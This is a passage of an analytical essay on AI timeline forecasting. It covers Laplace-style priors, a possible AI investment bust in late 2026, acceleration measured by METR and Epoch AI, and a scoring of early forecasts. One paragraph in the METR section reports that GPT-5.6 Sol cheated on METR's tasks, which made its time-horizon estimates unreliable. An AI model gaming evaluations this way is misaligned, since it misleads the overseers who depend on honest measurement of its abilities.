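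These figures are higher because failure in the early decades was more predictable and so counts for less. But this version assumes only that at least one achievement is missing. If we knew that several difficult and unrelated ones remained, the forecast would be much lower. Davidson gave each achievement Laplace's generous starting chance of 50 percent and found that if three remained, the chance of success by 2036 would fall to 0.8 percent.

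Robin Hanson, who also reviewed a draft, begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by noting that readers of imperfect mathematical papers have to dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. The key assumption here is the first-trial probability. The formulas are exact, but this probability is a judgement, and changing it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year forecast about sixfold.

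Another academic reviewer objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI may want to treat an 8 percent chance based on four doubtful reference classes differently from one based on thousands of similar cases. The reviewer also pointed out that the chance of success could change for reasons outside the model, such as a government hostile to AI research. Davidson agreed that his report probably left out such considerations and said it should be read as one perspective among several.

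### What the prior leaves out

Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and been told each year only the inputs to AI research and that AGI had not arrived. This person would not know that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 or that language models could answer difficult questions by 2023, so the calculation counts both years as failures, the same as any other year without AGI.

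Davidson left out partial progress on purpose. Coefficient Giving explains that the result is a starting point, which a forecaster should raise or lower using more detailed evidence. In 2021, Davidson thought this evidence made AGI less likely in the next few years than his method implied, because the best systems were still far from human-level across many tasks.

Hanson also bases his case for a long wait on his respondents' estimates of how little of the distance their fields had covered, which this method ignores. If those estimates were right, the slow decades count for much more than the 9 percent calculated above. By the same reasoning, years in which AI covered a lot of the distance should raise the forecast, even though the method counts them as failures.

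## Allowing for another bust

A forecast that extends AI's recent pace assumes that companies will keep increasing their spending as they have recently. To allow for a bust, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely one is, how much it would slow progress and how long the slowdown would last. Knowing that AI has had winters before isn't enough to estimate any of these.

People use "bust" to mean a fall in share prices, cuts in spending on research and compute, or slower improvement in AI's abilities. Only slower improvement in abilities postpones human-level AI, and falling share prices or spending cuts can take years to slow that improvement, if they do at all.

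### From share prices to slower progress

When a company's share price falls, selling new shares raises less money, and lenders may charge the company more because they think it is more likely to default. A firm that depends on outside money may then have to cut spending within months, while a firm with large profits from other businesses can keep spending for as long as its managers and shareholders are willing.

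Compute responds later still, because builders finish the data centres they have started and the installed chips keep running. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google telling investors that its servers generally have useful lives of six years. A cut in spending therefore slows the growth of compute but doesn't usually reduce the total.

The slowdown can still be large. Suppose a company buys 100, 200 and 400 chips in three successive years, so it owns 700. If it doubles its order again, it will own 1,500 a year later, but if it halves its order to 200, it will own 900. Its compute still grows by 29 percent in the second case, but that is only a third as many doublings as in the first. If abilities improve by a similar amount with each doubling, as chess ratings roughly did, progress from compute will also slow to a third of its former rate.

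Researchers would keep improving their methods during a bust, and chips would become cheaper to rent as other customers gave them up. Both would soften its effect.

### Two crashes that did not stop the technology

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost more than half their value over the next five years. Spending on construction kept rising until 1847, because Parliament had already approved many lines and investors had promised to pay for their shares in instalments. Spending then fell by more than half between 1847 and 1850. The network still grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to about 6,000 in 1850.

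The internet followed a similar course. The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Telecommunications companies cut their capital spending roughly in half. But the number of internet users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005, and the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3 percent to about 30 percent. Cables laid during the boom helped make these connections cheap.

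These cases show that investors can lose heavily while a technology spreads and improves. They are weaker evidence about how a bust affects research. Engineers already had working locomotives in 1845, so most of what remained was to build more railways. Human-level AI may still need discoveries, and researchers may need expensive experiments to make them. Railways and the internet are also famous because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample of technologies that went through a bust.

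The railway figures give an idea of the delay, since spending peaked two years after share prices. American federal spending on AI also lagged behind the market in the late 1980s.

### The market fall of late 2026

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October 2026. By the close on 5 November it had fallen about 12 percent, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) covers the steep drop that day, when investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. They were already worried about higher interest rates and whether AI would earn back what companies were spending on it.

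A month later, on 4 December, the index closed at almost the same level, 24,187, after a fall. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links the fall to disappointing sales at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent that day, but Nvidia also had other problems, including a late financial report.

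Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 percent to a record on the same day, according to the Chinese market report *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (每日经济新闻, 2026), so investors were not abandoning every AI company.

So far this is a fall in share prices, and it is small compared with the 78 percent fall of 2000–2002. The pressure on spending is greatest at smaller companies. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, lost half or more of their market value in the month after the October record, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a new high. Reuters also reports that analysts at the bank UBS estimate that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028. If they are right, some of the loss of compute would come about two years after the market fell.

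The largest companies had not cut back by the end of October. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to invest $720–740 billion in 2026 and more in 2027. But they announced these plans before the November falls, so the plans can't show how they responded. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that by 12 November Wall Street analysts were lowering their forecasts of AI spending, while companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years ahead.

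### Reasons to expect a repeat

Historians count only one or two general busts in AI, but the last one damaged the field's reputation for about twenty years. The present boom also depends on revenue that companies have not yet earned. At their latest rates, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues total about $118 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the four largest spenders are investing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those four also earn money from AI and some of what they are building will last for decades. Still, their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

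Anthropic has also committed to spend far more than it earns. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $17 billion of revenue that quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company is counting on continued growth, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Growing 47 percent every quarter would still more than quadruple its revenue in a year, but few companies keep that up for long.

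Large commitments also spread one company's trouble to others. On the day investors worried about OpenAI's sales, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, and the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom also fell sharply.

Senator, who compares the present boom with that of expert systems, notes that 78 percent of organisations now use AI for at least one purpose. But he also cites an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' trials of generative AI, which produces text and images, were failing. Similarly, a few expert systems, such as XCON, were valuable successes, but many buyers gained little.

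### What the 1980s boom lacked

The strongest reason to doubt another bust is that so many people now pay to use AI. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text and other data its models process, rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These customers can stop paying as soon as the product disappoints, so growth in this revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration or a research grant. But the revenue could also fall quickly if customers cut costs in a recession.

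Today's boom is also far larger than the one in the 1980s. Senator gives corporate investment in AI as more than $252 billion in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in 1985, which is more than 80 times as much even after inflation. Lisp machines, the specialised computers for expert systems, came from small firms that sold mainly to research laboratories, whereas Nvidia and other very rich companies make today's AI chips. A large boom can still collapse, but these companies can survive a bad year more easily than the makers of Lisp machines could.

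AI funding also comes from more places than it did in the 1970s, when a policy change at one military agency could hurt every leading American laboratory. AI companies now raise money from customers, lenders, technology firms and the public. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), news outlets reported in early November that Anthropic aimed to raise about $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Its shares were trading by early December, so investors were still willing to buy into AI during the sell-off. But these sources of funding are less independent than they look, since four companies make most of the largest investments and a fall in the market affects nearly every source.

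Having several products also makes a bust less likely when one of them disappoints. In 2018, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reported fears that late self-driving cars would cause a new winter. Ford was promising fully autonomous cars for 2021. One computer scientist doubted that the technology was improving fast enough, and another critic thought deep learning had slowed. The cars did take longer than their makers had promised, but investment in AI grew as language models improved. Expert systems had no comparable successor ready when they disappointed their buyers.

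Senator describes three ways a boom can end: in disillusionment, as with expert systems; in a gradual return to realistic expectations; or in an "explosion", when the technology transforms the world as its supporters had hoped. He puts the internet in the last group. But internet investors first suffered one of the worst crashes in history, so a forecaster can expect both a crash and a transformation.

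### Putting a bust into the forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a bust that halves the pace of progress for six years. AI would then make only as much progress in those six years as it would otherwise have made in three, so the bust would delay it by three years. Multiplying by the 30 percent chance gives an average delay of 0.9 years.

The 30 percent is a judgement, but the record gives some guidance. Two AI winters began in the 70 years from 1956 to 2026. If a new one were equally likely to start in any year, the chance of one starting in the next ten years would be about 25 percent, or about 13 percent if Haigh is right that there was only one. Both figures are probably too low, because a winter is more likely to start during a boom with falling share prices than in an average year. The three-in-four rate that Warren and Gildea found for booms with a large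 physical buildout is probably too high here, because a bust can ruin investors without slowing the technology much. Using that rate would raise the average delay to 2.25 years.

The evidence that a bust would halve the pace of progress is weaker. Chess programs kept improving at their usual rate through both supposed winters, and the compute used to train notable learning systems kept growing. A new bust might do more damage, however, because today's leading systems depend on much larger investments. If progress ran at half speed for twenty years, the length of the winter that Haigh describes, it would be delayed by ten years. Weighted by the chance of such a slowdown, the expected delay is three years.

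The effect on the median date depends on when the forecaster expects human-level AI to arrive. In the table, any bust starts at the beginning of 2029. Each row is for a forecaster who thinks that, without a bust, human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the period shown.

| Expected period of arrival | Median without a bust | Delay to the median | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
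| 2027–2030 | end of 2028 | none | 2 months |
| 2027–2034 | end of 2030 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2027–2038 | end of 2032 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2027–2066 | end of 2046 | 11 months | 10 months |

A bust that begins in 2029 can't delay a system that arrived in 2028. A system that would have arrived at the end of 2030 still needs two years of progress when the bust begins. At half speed, that progress takes four years, so the bust delays the system by two years instead of three. Only a system that would have arrived after 2031 is delayed by the full three years.

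For the two earliest forecasts, the median moves by less than the average. The average includes the full length of every delay, but the median doesn't move when the delay affects a system that would have arrived after the median date anyway. The difference is greatest for a rare disaster. If there were a 30 percent chance that AI research stopped for good today, the average wait would be infinite, but the median in the last row would move only from the end of 2046 to the middle of 2055.

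Forecasters should add this allowance only to forecasts based on years of rapid growth. The estimates from Hanson's first respondents and Davidson's count of failed years already cover periods when AI was out of favour, so adding a full allowance for another winter would count some of those slow years twice.

### When a lost input costs little

An interruption to AI development need not delay its results by the same amount. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that this is probably a slight underestimate.

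Six weeks is 42 days, so about 95 percent of the lost time would have no lasting effect. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can use the time to find better methods, and other companies can keep training their own models.

A shorter pause can delay progress more if companies repeat it. Anthropic also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to develop its successors. Lifland reports that if this continued while AI increasingly took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. If the wait were 60 to 90 days for every improved model, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These delays are very uncertain because they are estimates from a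 model of how AI will speed up its own development.

A bust would resemble the repeated waits more than the single delay, because it could reduce many companies' compute, staff and experiments for years. The AI Futures Project thinks a much longer delay is possible if everyone slows down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the project's proposal to postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 by slowing research across the field. A bust would probably slow research less than that, because companies that still had money would have good reason to continue.

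## Weighing the recent trend against the long record

AI progressed slowly for about forty years, from 1970 to 2010, and has progressed quickly in the roughly fifteen years since. A forecaster who gives every year equal weight will expect mostly slow progress. One who thinks something changed around 2012 may largely disregard the slow years because conditions were different then. The choice between these approaches depends on whether AI has had a trend break, a lasting change in how fast a quantity grows.

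One or two fast years don't establish a break in the trend. Progress is uneven, so anyone looking back can find a date when it seems to speed up. A convincing case needs the same measure on both sides of that date and a change larger than the usual ups and downs. A line fitted to the data after the break should also predict later results better than a line fitted to the whole record. The case is stronger if unrelated measures speed up at about the same time, and if there is a known cause that is likely to last.

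### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit, evaluates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

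GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon of the best models has been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. That is an eightfold increase each year. The models improved so fast that METR ran short of hard tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

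Metavert also describes cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's June 2026 estimate for the model was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress was still exponential on some abilities, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, though METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

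The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

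The scale may still distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady improvement in ability could look like a sudden burst as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. GPT-5 was already beyond that range, so this effect can't explain the growth since August 2025.

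### Epoch AI's index and the break of 2024

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average would not work because companies test their models on different things and old tests become too easy, so a statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In a similar index for mathematics, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Chess ratings use nearly the same formula, with an opponent in place of the question.

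The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, each among the highest scores when the model was released.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The size of the change depends on the starting date. The best score rose less than two points in the 13 months before April 2024, so part of the later rise may have made up for an unusually flat year. It rose an average of 10.5 points a year from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain.

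In a more demanding test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked which best predicted the following months. It then added the next result and repeated the test. On three of four measures, a single straight line did worse than two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, a skill they learn largely by trial and error on problems with known answers. They started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

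The three measures (Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index) overlap heavily in what they test. Most of it is programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error. Progress on the fourth measure, which allowed only five attempts at each programming problem and no outside tools, did not speed up. But that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for a change in trend could easily have missed one.

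There is thus good evidence that progress accelerated in 2024 on tasks that a computer can check. But progress was already fast by then, twelve years after AlexNet, so a forecaster can't use this acceleration to date the end of the slow decades.

### Paid freelance work

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had been paid to do. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took the professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of about 25 each. The agent attempts each project in full, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

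The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, or six projects out of 240. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 4.2 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the increase came from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models it tested in the summer also had stronger tools.

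Percentages can exaggerate a change in pace, as they did with the chess program's results against the champion. Converting them to chess ratings partly corrects for this. A player expected to score 2.5 percent of the points is rated about 636 points below the opponent, and one expected to score 41.3 percent is about 61 below. On this scale, agents would have gained about 575 points in 13 months, while chess programs, at 46 points a year, needed more than 12 years to gain that much. The comparison is loose, because 240 different projects are not repeated games against one opponent, but it suggests that the jump is more than an effect of measuring in percentages.

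Unlike many jobs, a freelance project comes with complete instructions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on these benchmarks to rise along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole occupations. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

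### Two old mathematical problems

In November 2026, AI helped settle two problems that mathematicians had long thought far out of reach. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

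The other problem, VP ≠ VNP, dates from the late 1970s and concerns whether the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, is hard to compute. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that it is. According to these proofs, any method that uses only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows explosively as the table gets larger.

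The main difference between these results and Deep Blue's victory is breadth. Both could count as success on the kind of task that always improved, since proofs also have exact rules and a computer can check them. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software, do freelance projects and answer questions about almost anything. During the slow decades, each success generally needed its own program, and progress on one task did little for the others.

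### Why no series reaches back to the 1970s

METR's measurements start with models from 2019, Epoch AI's index starts in 2021 and the Remote Labor Index starts in 2025, so none can show directly how much faster AI is improving now than in 1980. Testing old programs today wouldn't help much. SHRDLU, the expert system R1 and nearly every program written in the following forty years would almost certainly score zero on the Remote Labor Index. Those zeros would hide any progress, just as losses to the champion hid progress in weak chess programs.

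The records that do span both periods measure something narrower. The chess record covers only one game. Growth in training compute sped up sharply around 2010, but compute is an input to AI research, not a measure of its results. The case for a break between the slow decades and the present therefore depends on comparing recent scores with a different kind of evidence, old accounts of how little programs could do outside narrow settings. The contrast is too large to doubt for language, but less clear for judgement and physical work.

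### What sceptics say in 2026

Few sceptics now rest their case on the slow decades alone. Senator's comparison of the present boom with that of expert systems comes closest. The sceptics' best current evidence is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts based on test scores with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The test scores implied that models could complete, 80 percent of the time, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found.

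Naam argues from present data, but his figures fit a pattern seen in early AI programs. The 1954 translation program and SHRDLU both did well in settings their builders had prepared and failed outside them. If today's models are similar, their test scores are a poor guide to when they will be able to do most human work.

A large gap need not mean a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take only 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, so the delay may be getting longer. However, four months is a short period for judging a trend, and the Remote Labor Index, whose tasks are messier than METR's, rose quickly over the past year. Unlike SHRDLU, today's models already do some real work, though much less reliably than their test scores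 suggest.

### A calculation with two regimes

Suppose AI progress follows one of two regimes. In the slow regime, programs improve at a few well-defined tasks and barely at all at the rest, as they did from 1970 to 2010. In the fast regime, general methods improve many abilities at once. Based on the long record, a forecaster starts with an 80 percent belief that the slow regime still holds, or odds of 4 to 1. If the recent results are 20 times as likely under the fast regime, the odds become 4 to 20, and the belief in the slow regime falls to 4/24, or about 17 percent.

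If *p* is the starting belief in the slow regime and the results are *L* times more likely under the fast regime than under the slow one, the updated belief in the slow regime is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*L*). The table gives this updated belief.

| Starting belief | *L* = 2 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 20 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 67% | 44% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 90% | 79% | 49% | 16% |
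| 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% | 50% |

The length of the slow period affects only the starting belief, and forty years can't justify extreme confidence by themselves. After 40 years without a break, Laplace's rule gives a 41/57, or 72 percent, chance of 16 more. Someone who originally thought the chance of a break in the first year was 1 in 100 would say 90 percent, and someone who thought it was 1 in 300 would say 95 percent. A forecaster who starts at 99 percent must have some other reason, such as a belief that present methods lack something essential.

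Readers probably disagree more about *L*, which depends on what we would expect to see under the slow regime. Fast progress on tasks with checkable answers was always possible under that regime, so a high score on METR's coding tasks or a proof in Lean is less surprising than it first appears. Fast improvement in ordinary conversation or in many kinds of freelance work is harder to reconcile with the slow regime.

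A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. The same models, trained in the same way, produced all the scores, so the measures may not be independent. If three independent measures each favoured the fast regime by a factor of 3, together they would favour it by 27. If all three reflected a single improvement in coding, the combined factor would still be about 3, and the starting belief of 80 percent would fall only to 57 percent. The breadth of what one model can do is the best reason to choose a number nearer 20.

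The forecaster should then weight the forecast for each regime by that regime's probability, instead of assuming an average speed. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years in the fast regime and a 2 percent chance in the slow one. The combined chance is about 42 percent if the slow regime has a probability of 17 percent, and about 12 percent if it has a probability of 79 percent. Even a reader who mostly trusts the long record should therefore take early arrival seriously.

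The calculation leaves out the possibility that the pace changes again. A fast regime could speed up further or run into limits.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If better models speed up research, that research may produce better models sooner, and progress could become faster than the recent trend.

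The most detailed study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's version of Epoch AI's index as over the previous year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

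METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders can't check this guess properly because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if METR is right. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If the two normally contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour must increase by the square of the speedup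 in methods, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings her estimate to around ten times. She argues that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. He models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace then takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if that compute also doubles. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

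Another explanation hardly involves AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts by a blogger of that name, points out that the 2024 break appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which had a similar break in late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may have just started large-scale training of reasoning models later. If so, each company's speedup was a one-time change and gives no reason to expect another.

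A small experiment provides some evidence that AI directly speeds up AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using a model that METR assigned at random. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot on one well-defined task, and choosing what to research may be harder to speed up. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

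These results make further acceleration a serious possibility, but they don't justify assuming that the pace will double every year. One company's speed-up over one year, which has at least three competing explanations, is far less evidence than Epoch AI had for the 2024 break.

### What could slow the trend

Training compute for leading models has been growing fivefold a year, which would make it 625 times larger after four years. If chips do twice as much work per unit of electricity every two years, the largest training run would then need about 156 times as much electricity as now. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects electricity use by all data centres to only double between 2025 and 2030. A single run uses a small part of that total, so it can grow faster for a while, but not at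 this rate for long. The agency also expects delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory and chip packaging to hold back construction, apart from any difficulty in paying for it.

The supply of text is another limit. If a company uses 625 times the compute to increase the size of its network and the amount of training text by the same factor, it needs 25 times the text. People will not write that much in four years. Companies can also train models on text that other models generate, and they can spend more of the compute on practice problems instead, as they do with reasoning models.

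Forecasters who expect electricity or chips to run short should predict slower growth in training compute, but not necessarily a return to the pace of the slow decades. If training compute doubled only once a year, it would double less than half as often as it does now, but still nearly twice as often as it did between 1952 and 2010.

Tasks that nobody can check quickly may be the harder limit. Trial and error works well when a computer can mark thousands of answers an hour. Nobody can mark a choice of research direction, a business strategy or a design for a new test that way, and some of these may take years to prove right or wrong. METR's ratings of models' test designs suggest that models are improving at such work, but Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. If skill at coding and mathematics carries over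 to these tasks, the recent trend is a fair guide to human-level AI. If it mostly doesn't, AI could keep improving very fast on the measured tasks and much more slowly on the rest.

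## Scoring earlier forecasts of human-level AI

Enough old forecasts about AI can now be checked to show that cautious ones were right about some things and wrong about others. People who doubted that human-level AI would arrive in the twentieth century were right, and sceptics have also been fairly accurate about robots and driverless cars. But cautious forecasts from 2021 and 2022 about AI's abilities in language and mathematics were much too low.

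Old forecasts are hard to score fairly. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little from them, because many were vague and few gave probabilities. He noticed that writers usually argue for or against trusting long-range forecasts by listing famous successes or failures. In AI, the most famous failures are forecasts made by the field's founders.

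### What the founders expected

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser, who read the early predictions in context, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people could keep those jobs even if machines could do everything, since it would be most profitable to use machines where their advantage was largest. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about ability, which was wrong.

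The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates more often. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 for a machine that would set off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Each forecast was for roughly twenty years after he made it.

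Marvin Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". The first forecast is hard to call wrong because he said only "might", but thirty years after the second, nobody had come close to solving the problem.

The most extreme forecast is attributed to Minsky, but he may not have made it. In 1970 a Life magazine article quoted him as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The reporter was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and writing that a robot could explore the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take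 from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

Other experts were doubtful. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. John Pierce, who later led the committee that criticised machine translation, answered Minsky's optimism by asking, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

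These sceptics looked at what the programs could not do and asked how anyone would get from there to human ability. They could not cite decades of slow progress, because the field was less than ten years old. Shannon even warned against extrapolating in a straight line, since technology tends to grow exponentially.

### Was AI always twenty years away?

The 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists gives a better idea of expert opinion than the founders' quotations do. The 27 percent who expected human-level AI within 20 years were wrong by 1992. Another 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and that period ended in 2022 without a system that most people would call human-level. The largest group, the 42 percent who said more than 50 years, was right.

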